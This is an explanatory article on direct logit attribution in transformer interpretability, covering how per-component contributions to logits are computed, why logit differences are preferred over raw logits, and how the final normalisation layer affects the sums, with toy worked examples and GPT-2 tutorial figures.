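# Direct logit attribution: adding up what each part of a transformer contributes to its output, and how the sum misleads

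## The residual stream, the logits and where the method came from

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a technique for analysing transformers, the kind of neural network behind GPT, Claude and most other language models. It splits the score that a model gives to one possible next word into the amounts contributed by each piece of the network. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda picks it as one of two favourites among the field's core tools. It needs only one run of the model and some arithmetic. However, it is easy to read too much into the results, because a piece of the network can matter a great deal while adding nothing directly to the score.

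### How a transformer arrives at a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A leading space counts as part of the token, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens. At every position in a sequence, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

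A transformer first uses a lookup table, the embedding, to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, the smallest version). GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the vector at a given position is the starting value plus everything the layers have added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through it. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so a later layer can remove an earlier addition only by adding its negative.

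Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, and heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. Each head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including that one. The dot product of query and key gives each position a score, and the head turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. The head also computes a value vector from the residual stream at each of these positions, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The result is the head's write at the current position, a vector of the same length as the residual stream.

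Code for attention usually concatenates the heads' averaged values and multiplies the result by one large matrix, which makes it hard to see that the heads contribute separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's values by its own block and adding up the results gives exactly the same output. This identity is what allows direct logit attribution to give each head its own number.

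An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2 small), applies a fixed non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron with its own output vector, so the layer's output is again a sum, with one term for each neuron (its activation times its output vector) plus a constant.

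The model's last component is the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final residual stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, gives an example. In its prompt, John and Mary go to the store, John hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. For the next token, GPT-2 small gives " Mary" a logit of 18.09, " the" 15.38 and " John" 15.35. The probabilities are 70%, 4.7% and 4.5%. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit would not change them. The difference of 2.74 between the two names makes " Mary" about fifteen times as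 likely as " John".

Between the last layer and the unembedding stands a normalisation layer, which rescales the final vector and which the next few paragraphs leave aside.

### Why the score splits into votes

The final residual stream is a sum of writes, and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, which distributes over addition. If U is the unembedding and a, b and c are three writes, then U(a + b + c) = Ua + Ub + Uc. The model adds up the writes and scores the total, but scoring each write separately and adding up the scores gives the same result. Scoring them separately also gives one number per component, where a component is anything that writes to the residual stream.

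Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding vector for "Paris" is (1, 2). The embedding is (1, 0), a head writes (0, 3) and an MLP layer writes (2, −1). These add up to (3, 2), whose dot product with (1, 2) gives "Paris" a logit of 7. The embedding contributes 1 to that logit, the head 6 and the MLP layer 0. The vector the MLP layer writes is not small, but it is at right angles to the unembedding vector for "Paris", so it doesn't change the logit.

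People call these numbers votes because each component contributes an amount for or against a token, and the token with the highest total ranks first. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a toy example in which one head contributes 1.5 toward "fox" and another contributes 0.6 toward "dog", and it describes the heads as voting for those tokens.

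Real models can look much like this. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how three models of three to four billion parameters label sentences after seeing a few examples with made-up labels. On each prompt, the contributions of all heads and MLP layers sum to within 0.05 nats of the model's logit for the answer (one nat is one unit on the logit scale). No single head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so it takes at least seven heads to contribute 1.3 nats to an answer's logit.

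The voting metaphor is less apt in suggesting that components act independently. Voters don't normally see earlier ballots, whereas a later component reads a residual stream that contains every earlier write, and may amplify or cancel those writes. The toy example with the fox and the dog allows for this, since its MLP layer can strengthen or counteract the heads' votes.

DLA divides the output of an unmodified run among the model's parts. To check what this seems to show, researchers use two other techniques that change the run.

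Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its output on another input, then runs the rest of the model. If performance on the task changes a lot, the component mattered. If it hardly changes, the component probably didn't matter, though other parts may have made up for the loss.

Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies one internal activation from the first run into the second. A larger shift in the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" means that the activation carries more of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

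### From the logit lens to circuit analysis

The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens and popularized the idea of applying the output matrix to internal vectors. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers long. Nostalgebraist took the stream partway through the network, such as after the twelfth or thirty-third layer, and applied the output matrix as if it were the final stream, to see which tokens scored highest.

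Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, and somewhat later ones tended to give words of the right grammatical type. Predictions improved in the layers after that and were often close to the final output well before the last layer. After "model with 175", the intermediate prediction was "million", the final prediction was a comma, and the true next word was "billion". When the correct next word was a repeat of "plasma", it appeared as the prediction only in the last few layers.

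Applying the output matrix to earlier layers might not have worked, because a network could in principle rotate its internal vectors at every layer. That would lose no information but would make the output matrix useless anywhere except at the end. Nostalgebraist's explanation for why it worked was that each layer adds to the existing vector, which tends to keep the coordinates the same throughout, and that training with a penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

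The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream state at once, so it can show that "Paris" is the leading prediction by layer 30 but not which heads and MLP layers made it so. Nostalgebraist acknowledged this limit, describing the lens as a view of what GPT "believes" after each step, not of how the belief changes within a step. In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to the post linking to a notebook that explores the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately.

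Elhage and colleagues, writing from the AI company Anthropic in December 2021, came at the matter from the weights. They began with the smallest transformer possible, one with no layers at all, whose logits are the product U·E of unembedding and embedding. Such a model sees only the current token, so the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Adding one attention layer turns the model into a product of three factors: embedding, attention layer, unembedding. Multiplying out that product, a step they call path expansion, gives a sum with one term for every route from input token to output logit:

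logits = U·E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (U·Oʰ·Vʰ·E)

The first term is the route that bypasses the heads. Each remaining term is the route through one head h. Aʰ is the head's attention pattern, which determines the positions it reads from, and Vʰ and Oʰ are its value and output matrices. The sign ⊗ means that Aʰ acts on positions and the bracket acts on the vector at each position. Multiplying out the bracket gives a table of the effect that each token the head might attend to has on the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so computing it is not enough to understand it.

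A second layer adds routes that pass through two heads in turn. The number of two-head routes grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of longer routes grows even faster. Removing the two-head routes made little difference in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, but this may not hold in a deep model.

The step closest to today's DLA is in a figure caption. The figure follows an induction head through the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Beside the attention pattern, the figure shows a "logit effect", which is the head's actual output on that text, multiplied by the unembedding and read off at the token that really comes next. This is the head's direct logit attribution, though the figure doesn't use that name. Because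 the head's output comes from the actual run, it already includes whatever first-layer heads wrote and this head passed along. This combines the separate routes of the path expansion into a single number per head, so the number of terms stays manageable however many layers the model has.

The algebra is this clean because most of the paper deals with models that have no MLP layers, and its equations ignore layer normalisation. An appendix explains how to put most of the normalisation back.

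Sources describe DLA's origins slightly differently. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a paper on how models recall facts, calls it an extension of the logit lens. Elhage and colleagues grant that their approach rests on a similar observation, but conclude that the residual stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study", since it is only the sum of what many heads and neurons have written. The arithmetic supports both descriptions, because the contributions of every component through layer 30 add up to the logit lens reading at layer 30, provided both use the same normalisation scale. Between 2020 and 2021, the unit of analysis changed from the running total to each component's contribution.

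In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the measure to a language model with MLP layers and normalisation. They traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk, and their paper became a template for later work on circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task. They first found the heads that act directly on the output by intervening on the model with a refined form of activation patching. They then took the dot product of each head's write with a name's unembedding vector to learn what those heads were doing. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the final normalisation leaves these dot products wrongly scaled, and report that more complicated corrections gave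 similar results.

Later practice often reverses that order. TransformerLens repeats the same analysis quickly and with deliberately less rigor, starting with direct logit attribution as the main technique for working backwards from the output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites the 2021 and 2022 papers together as the source of the method.

Nanda illustrates the method with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with " Paris". For GPT-2 small, DLA would return a signed number for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, plus one for the embedding, showing how much each pushed the model towards " Paris". In Nanda's sketch of the mechanism, early layers work out the tower's location and store it at the position of " Tower". A later head, operating at " in", attends back to " Tower", retrieves the location and writes a vector that the unembedding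 turns into a high logit for " Paris". That head would have one of the highest numbers. The early layers' work at " Tower" would not be counted, because it happens at a different position from the one where the model makes its prediction.

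## Computing each component's contribution and choosing what to attribute

Most mistakes in direct logit attribution come from leaving out a write, reading the wrong position or choosing a target that doesn't match the question.

### The procedure

Direct logit attribution is computed for a chosen prompt and position. To explain a next-token prediction, the position should be the last one in the prompt, because the residual stream there produces the logits for the next token. It helps if the answer is a single token. A longer answer can be tracked by its first token, but only if no competing answer starts with the same token. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studies models that have learned contradictory biographies, such as two that list different universities for the same person. Its synthetic dataset is designed so that the first token of each name identifies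 the name.

Next, run the model once and store every write at the chosen position. The writes are the token embedding, the position embedding if the model has one, the output of every head and every MLP layer, and the biases (constant vectors that layers add whatever the input). The contribution of component i to the logit of token t is then

contribution(i, t) = (cᵢ · uₜ) / s

Here cᵢ is the component's write, uₜ is the token's unembedding vector, and s is the frozen scale, the number by which the final normalisation divided the residual stream in this run. The examples below leave out normalisation by setting s to 1. Adding up the contributions gives the logit:

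logit(t) = Σᵢ (cᵢ · uₜ) / s + bₜ

The last term is a constant for each token that doesn't depend on the prompt. Some models have no such constant.

In TransformerLens, the function `logit_attrs` divides a stack of writes by the stored scale and computes their dot products with the token's direction (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). If the user also supplies an incorrect token, the function first subtracts that token's direction from the correct token's, so the results are contributions to a logit difference.

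A second function lists the writes. For GPT-2 small it returns 159 rows: 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, two embeddings and one row for accumulated biases. Splitting the MLP layers into neurons replaces 12 of those rows with 36,864. The separate neurons' outputs don't include the MLP biases, so the function adds those biases to the bias row when it splits the layers. It leaves them out otherwise, because a whole layer's output already includes its bias.

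Positions are easy to mix up because the library can return contributions for all of them at once. An example in its documentation looks for the part of a tiny model that contributes most to " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the". The result has ten rows (two embeddings and eight attention layers) and seven positions. The code treats these 70 numbers as one list, finds the largest at index 5, and reads that index as a row number, which gives the attention output of layer 3. But the list covers all seven positions of the first row before the second row starts, so entry 5 is actually the token embedding at " cross", which isn't the position that predicts " road".

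The last step is to check that the rows add up to the model's own logit or logit difference. The TransformerLens tutorial does this for eight prompts about people giving things to each other, and gets an average logit difference of 3.552 from both the rows and the model. They match partly because of the choice of prompts. The projections leave out the constant bₜ, which in GPT-2 comes from the final normalisation and favours " John" over " Mary" by about 1. Each pair of names appears in both roles, so this preference cancels in the average. When John hands over the milk, the model's difference between " Mary" and " John" is 2.74, but the rows alone should sum to about 3.74 because the preference doesn't cancel on a single prompt.

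Small gaps can also come from rounding. Gao and Gao run their models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and their sums match to within about 0.05 nats. A large gap suggests that a row is missing or appears twice, or that the scale comes from the wrong position.

Published formulas sometimes leave out terms. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies transformers that classify elliptic curves, expresses the logit difference as a sum over heads and MLP layers only. The embedding and the biases also write to the residual stream, so the contributions from heads and MLP layers may not add up to the model's logit difference.

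Passing the check shows that the arithmetic is right, but not that the components do what we infer from their contributions, because the contributions add up whatever the components do. Gao and Gao point out that the decomposition is an accounting identity and doesn't test whether a proposed circuit is faithful to the model.

In the tutorial, nearly all of the 3.552 comes from attention layers. Attention in layer 9 greatly increases the difference, while attention in layers 10 and 11 reduces it. Splitting these layers into heads shows that L9H6 and L9H9 (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) have large positive contributions. L10H7 and L11H10 have large negative ones, and L10H7 alone multiplies the odds of the wrong name by about seven.

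### A worked example with Paris and Rome

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and four components write to it. The unembedding vector is (2, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Rome".

| Component | Write | Vote for Paris | Vote for Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Head A | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Head B | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| MLP layer | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
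| Sum | (3, 4) | 10 | 7 | 3 |

You can compute the last column by subtracting the votes for Rome from the votes for Paris. You can also subtract Rome's unembedding vector from Paris's, which gives (1, 0), and take the dot product of each write with the result. Both methods give the same numbers because the dot product is linear.

Head B contributes nothing to the Paris logit, and the MLP layer raises it a little. But head B also raises the Rome logit, which reduces Paris's lead, and the MLP layer raises both logits equally, which leaves the lead unchanged. The embedding adds 3 to the Paris logit but only 1 to its lead over Rome. Both measures are correct, but the contributions to the Paris logit explain how it reached 10, while the differences between the Paris and Rome contributions explain why Paris finished ahead.

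### Why differences matter more than raw logits

There is a short proof that probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Add the same number c to every logit z and apply softmax:

e^(zₜ + c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + c) = (e^c · e^zₜ) / (e^c · Σⱼ e^zⱼ) = e^zₜ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

The factor e^c cancels, leaving the original probability. A component that adds 5 to every logit therefore has an attribution of 5 for Paris but no direct effect on any probability. If Paris and Rome were the entire vocabulary, the MLP layer in the example would be a component of this kind.

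Logit differences don't have this problem. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log pₜ = zₜ − log Σⱼ e^zⱼ. The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting one token's log probability from another's leaves only the difference between their logits. Florencio and Barton (2025) derive this in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*. The difference of 3 between Paris and Rome therefore makes Paris e³, or about 20, times as likely as Rome. Once the scale is fixed, each component's contribution to the difference is an exact share of these log odds.

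### Choosing a rival, or using all of them

A logit difference requires a comparison token, and the choice of that token can reverse the results. If we add a third token, "the", with unembedding vector (3, −1), its logit is 5, which is 5 less than the logit for Paris. The table compares three targets for the same run.

| Component | Paris minus Rome | Paris minus "the" | Paris, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
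| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Head A | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Head B | −1 | 5 | 1.33 |
| MLP layer | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 2.67 |

Of all the heads, head A contributes most to choosing Paris over Rome and least to choosing Paris over "the". The reverse is true of head B. An analyst who ranked the heads by one of these logit differences and called the top one "the Paris head" would pick head A when comparing Paris with Rome and head B when comparing Paris with "the".

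Something similar could happen in GPT-2 small. After the sentence about the milk, the logit for " Mary" is 2.71 higher than for " the" and 2.74 higher than for " John". These totals are nearly equal, but a head that picks out the right name should matter for the gap with " John" and may contribute little to the gap with " the".

TransformerLens treats this narrowness as an advantage. Comparing " Mary" with " John" removes the parts of the task that the names share, such as working out that a person should come next and that a name fits better than " her". *Summing Up the Facts* objects that work on this task then leaves part of the behaviour unexplained, because the model also has to arrive at a name. The right target depends on which part of the behaviour the analyst wants to explain. The TransformerLens code warns that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult", and recommends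 that anyone studying a particular component also look at its effect on the whole vocabulary.

A third option is to centre the logit by subtracting the average logit of all tokens. This is done by replacing uₜ with uₜ − ū, where ū is the average of all unembedding vectors. The centred contribution equals the average of the contributions to every possible difference, including the token's difference from itself, which is zero. If the example's three tokens are the whole vocabulary, head A's centred contribution is (0 + 3 − 3) / 3 = 0, because its large contributions to the other two differences cancel.

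Centring subtracts a component's average contribution across the vocabulary, which removes any shift common to all tokens without requiring a rival token for comparison. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) centres contributions so that they measure how far a component raises the target's probability, not just its raw logit. They measure this only roughly, because the average gives every token equal weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit for Paris, 3 to the logit for Rome and nothing to the other tokens in GPT-2's large vocabulary. The average logit hardly changes, so the component's centred contribution to Paris is almost exactly 1. But if Paris and Rome each had a probability of nearly 50% beforehand, the component would lower the probability of Paris to about 12%.

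Some analyses centre the unembedding without mentioning it. For example, TransformerLens's tutorial loads GPT-2 with a setting that does this. Centring leaves every probability unchanged, but it means the logit of 18.09 given for " Mary" is how far that token's logit exceeds the average over the vocabulary. Single-token contributions from this tutorial are therefore not comparable with those from uncentred code, although logit differences would agree.

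### Why probabilities don't split into votes

People usually care about probabilities, but a head's contribution to a probability depends on what else the model has already added, because softmax is not linear. If Paris and Rome were the only tokens and started at even odds, adding the embedding's logit lead of 1 first would take Paris from 50% to 73%, and head A's lead of 3 would then take it to 98%, a gain of 25 percentage points. If head A came first, it would take Paris from 50% to 95%, a gain of 45 points, and the embedding would add only 3 points. Head A's contribution to the logit difference is 3 in either order.

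Applying softmax to each write separately doesn't help. In this two-token case the four writes would give Paris probabilities of 73%, 95%, 27% and 50%, which sum to about 245%.

Attributing only a token's logit also misses what the token gains when a component suppresses its rivals. A head that lowers Rome's logit by 2 and leaves Paris's unchanged makes Paris about seven times as likely relative to Rome, yet it contributes zero to Paris's logit. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) discuss this limitation in their own method, which starts from a logit, as DLA on a single token does, and sends the target token's unembedding vector backwards through the model to credit earlier components too.

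They test it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the task of choosing the right name. As they restore components in order of importance, the correct name's probability climbs above 140% of its normal level, then falls once they restore the components that lower it. They attribute the fall partly to scoring logits instead of probabilities and partly to approximation errors in their method.

Starting from the probability instead would create other difficulties. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when the model is 99.9% confident, so a method that distributes credit according to this gradient has almost none to distribute when the model is most confident. Jantsch and colleagues add that errors made at the softmax would spread through the whole backward pass.

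A logit difference solves part of the problem for DLA. The head that lowers Rome's logit by 2 contributes 2 to Paris minus Rome, but still contributes nothing to Paris minus "the". Jantsch and colleagues give negative name movers, heads that lower the correct name's logit, as an example of what attribution to logits misses. That example fits DLA less well, since two such heads, L10H7 and L11H10, are easy to find with TransformerLens as large negative contributions.

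### Splitting heads, MLP layers and features

A head's write is itself a sum, with one term for each position it attends to. Write αⱼ for the attention weight on position j, and oⱼ for the value vector there after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The contribution that the head brings from position j is

contribution(h, j, t) = αⱼ (oⱼ · uₜ) / s

This split can show that a head's small total is the sum of sizeable terms that cancel. Suppose head B in the example gives half its attention to " Tower", where oⱼ is (2, 1), and half to " in", where it is (−4, 3). The average is (−1, 2), as before. " Tower" contributes +2.5 to Paris and " in" contributes −2.5, so the head's total contribution is zero.

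*Summing Up the Facts* introduced this extension of DLA to measure separately what a head takes from the subject of a sentence and what it takes from the rest. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses the same split to add up the contributions from two groups of input tokens. However, the split assigns contributions to positions, and a position may hold information from more than its own token. By the middle of the network, for example, the full stop at the end of a sentence may carry information about the whole sentence. If a head reads that information, the split attributes that contribution to the full stop.

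The residual stream at the source position is also a sum of earlier writes, so the analyst can divide a head's contribution among those writes. *Logit Prisms* does this for a head in layer 15 that helps to predict a capital city. It first splits the head's contribution by input token, then splits the part from "France" by what each earlier layer wrote there. The largest part comes from the embedding of "France", which suggests that the head can read the capital more or less directly from it. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to "France".

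An MLP layer splits by neuron. If aₙ is a neuron's activation and wₙ its output vector, then

contribution(n, t) = aₙ (wₙ · uₜ) / s

The formula also works for the gated MLP layers in most recent models. Only the calculation of aₙ changes, because it uses two input projections. Storing every neuron's full write for one layer of GPT-2 small would take about 2.4 million numbers per position (3,072 neurons times 768 numbers). Computing wₙ · uₜ first reduces this to 3,072, and TransformerLens offers this as an option.

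Splitting a layer by neuron makes sense when the layer's total contribution is large. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, the second of two MLP layers has a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first and 7.5 times that of an individual attention head, across 50 trained models, so the paper examines that layer's neurons. A layer whose total is zero may still be worth examining, for the same reason as head B. The example's MLP layer could consist of one neuron that adds 2 to the lead of Paris over Rome and another that subtracts 2.

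The formulas for heads and neurons both multiply a weight by the dot product of an output vector with the target. Chen and colleagues base their method on this similarity. They describe attention and MLP layers as selecting from a list of values, with attention weights selecting among positions and activations among neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so their contributions can be exact and still hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to approximate a layer's output as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. If a feature has activation a_f and output direction d_f, its contribution is

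contribution(f, t) = a_f (d_f · uₜ) / s

These contributions sum to the layer's total only if you include two more rows, one for the approximation's bias and one for its error. The error row is the part of the layer's output that the approximation fails to reproduce, projected on the same target. If this row is large, the features explain only part of the layer's contribution, however clear their meanings are. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, transcoder features read and write at a single position. Splitting the final position's MLP output into these features therefore can't show which earlier tokens the information came from.

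### Averaging over prompts

Results from one prompt may reflect quirks of that prompt, so analysts usually average over many. The mean contributions still add up to the mean logit difference. The projection has to come before the averaging because each prompt has its own target. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the target is " Mary" minus " John" for one prompt and " John" minus " Mary" for the next, so averaging the two directions would give zero.

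Using each pair of names in both roles also lets the average cancel any preference for one name that is unrelated to the task. In the tutorial's prompts about Dan and Sid, the correct name's logit leads by 1.72 when it is " Dan" and by 5.28 when it is " Sid". If the two roles are otherwise alike, the model favors " Sid" by about 1.8 whoever receives the apple, and favors the correct name by about 3.5. Averaging the two prompts keeps the 3.5 and removes the 1.8. This is useful for studying how the model finds the recipient, but explaining the smaller lead for " Dan" requires looking at the prompts separately. Over all eight prompts, the lead averages 3.552 and ranges from 1.72 to 5.77.

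Averages can also mix cases in which the model behaves differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why instructions not to use a word sometimes fail, and splits the forbidden word's logit into contributions from attention and MLP layers. When the model follows the instruction, the MLP contribution is +9.7 and the attention contribution is −1.2. When it uses the word anyway, they are +12.4 and −0.8. A pooled average would show a positive MLP contribution and a slightly negative attention contribution, as in both groups, but would hide that the MLP contribution is 2.7 higher and the attention contribution 0.4 higher when the model uses the word.

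Averaging over prompts can hide contributions that change sign. Gao and Gao note that a head's contribution can be positive on one prompt and negative on another. A head that contributes +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half averages zero. Averaging absolute values, as the elliptic-curve paper does, avoids this cancellation but no longer shows whether a component's contribution was positive or negative.

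Another solution is to compare matched prompts and subtract their contributions. When Gao and Gao alter prompts for Qwen3-4B so that the other label becomes correct, the original label's lead falls by 1.33 nats. Attention in the last six layers accounts for 1.12 nats of the fall and attention in layers 21 to 29 for 0.36, while the late MLP layers offset 0.25. Fourteen heads account for half of the direct change. Subtraction removes anything that contributes equally to both prompts, such as a fixed preference for one label, and keeps sign changes that an average would cancel.

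## Handling the final normalisation layer

The formula for a contribution divides by a scale s, which comes from the normalisation layer between the last write and the unembedding. In the examples so far, s was set to 1. Everything else between the writes and the logits is linear in the models discussed so far, so whether the contributions are exact depends on this layer. Analysts treat it in several ways, which give different values for the contributions.

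### What the layer computes

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector x of d numbers, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, where σ = √((1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the average of the d numbers and σ is their standard deviation. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the model learns in training, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which has no centring and no bias:

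RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / ρ, where ρ = √((1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ² + ε)

The divisor ρ is the root mean square of the entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects x onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). Dividing by σ then rescales the centred vector onto a sphere of radius √d, which preserves its direction but discards its original length.

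LayerNorm would remove almost all the information from a two-dimensional state. It turns (3, 4), and any other pair whose second number is larger, into (−1, 1). The Paris and Rome example therefore continues with RMSNorm, with the gain set to 1 at first. The final state is (3, 4), so ρ = √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54. Dividing by ρ reduces the logit for Paris from 10 to 2.83 and the logit for Rome from 7 to 1.98. The difference falls from 3 to 0.849, so Paris is about 2.3 times as likely as Rome instead of 20 times.

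### Folding the linear steps into the unembedding

Only the division is a problem. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix P = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector of ones. Multiplying by the gain is also a fixed linear step, and the bias adds a constant. An analyst can therefore move all three out of the layer in advance:

ũₜ = P(γ ⊙ uₜ)

logit(t) = (x · ũₜ) / σ + β · uₜ

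The new vector ũₜ replaces the token's unembedding vector in every contribution. The last term is the constant bₜ from the earlier formula. For RMSNorm, the same formulas hold without P and β, and with ρ in place of σ. People call this step "folding", and TransformerLens can do it when it loads a model. *Logit Prisms* includes the gain in its projection matrix, which has the same effect.

Forgetting the gain can change which component looks most important. Suppose the example's gain is (0.5, 3). Multiplying by it changes the vector for Paris from (2, 1) to (1, 3), and the votes for Paris, before dividing by ρ, change as follows:

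| Component | Without the gain | With the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3 | 4 |
| Head A | 6 | 3 |
| Head B | 0 | 5 |
| MLP layer | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 15 |

Head A drops from first to joint last, and head B rises from last to first. The contributions to Paris minus Rome keep their order here because that direction is (1, 0) and the gain only halves it. In a real model, a difference direction has hundreds of non-zero entries, each with its own gain, so the order of those contributions can change too.

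The divisor can't be folded into the weights because it depends on x. Doubling the input of a linear function doubles its output, but RMSNorm gives the same output for 2x as for x (leaving ε aside), so no fixed matrix can replace it. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with batch normalisation, which uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance after training and so can be folded in completely. They suggest it might be worth training models with batch normalisation to avoid the difficulty.

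### Leaving the layer out

The simplest treatment is to ignore the layer and project the raw writes. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* does this, introducing its decomposition of the logit with the words "Ignoring layer normalization". Within one head, its method compares the contribution from the system's instruction with the contribution from a conflicting user instruction. It edits the head if the user's contribution is larger by more than a set margin.

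Leaving out the divisor matters little for this purpose. Every component at a given position shares the same positive divisor, so dividing can't change which of two contributions is larger, or their ratio. But a margin of 0.1 before dividing by 3.54 is a margin of 0.03 on the logit scale. Leaving out the gain would be more serious because it can change which contribution is larger. On tests with conflicting instructions, the edits raised accuracy at following the system's instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%. This is good evidence that the method picks useful heads, but it doesn't show that the contributions have the right size.

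Contributions can be compared across prompts only after each is divided by its own prompt's normalisation divisor. Suppose head A also writes (3, 0) on a second prompt, where the final residual stream has twice the norm. Its raw contribution to the Paris minus Rome logit difference is 3 on both prompts, but its actual contribution is 0.849 on the first and 0.424 on the second. Averaging raw contributions therefore gives too much weight to prompts where the final residual stream has a large norm.

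*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses a score of this kind to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer's wording doesn't appear in the relevant passage. The formula projects each head's write onto the answer token's unembedding vector and averages over answers from many prompts. It leaves out the normalisation layer's gain and divisor, so the scores are not amounts of logit, but the ranking was still useful. On Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 top-scoring heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero, while ablating the 50 heads chosen by the strongest competing method reduced it to 0.292.

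The normalisation scale also differs between positions in the same prompt. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the first token's residual stream in GPT-2 Medium is typically close to ten times as long as the streams at other positions. Using the first position's scale for a prediction at the last position could make every contribution several times too small.

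### Freezing the scale

The standard method is to take the divisor from the actual run and hold it constant. This makes the layer linear, so the contributions sum exactly to the model's logit (apart from the constant bₜ). In the example, dividing the old contributions to Paris minus Rome by 3.54 gives 0.283 for the embedding, 0.849 for head A, −0.283 for head B and 0 for the MLP layer. These add up to the correct total, 0.849.

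These numbers don't correctly predict the effect of removing a write, because this also changes the divisor. The MLP layer contributes 0 to the difference, so the frozen scale predicts no change when its write is removed. But removing it leaves the state at (3, 3), the divisor falls to 3, and the difference rises from 0.849 to 1.0. Without head B, the state is (4, 2) and the difference is 1.265, while the frozen scale predicts 1.131.

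There is a formula for this discrepancy. Let v be the target direction, here Paris minus Rome, and let ρ′ be the divisor after removing write c. The direct effect of c is the drop in the target when c is removed and the layer normalises again. It differs from the frozen-scale contribution by

direct effect − contribution = v · (x − c) × (1/ρ − 1/ρ′)

The first factor is the unnormalised score that the other components leave behind, and the second measures how much the divisor changes. Neither factor includes the component's own vote, so a component with no vote can still have a direct effect. The frozen scale happens to be exactly right for head A because the state without head A is (0, 4), where the score is zero and changing the divisor has no effect on it.

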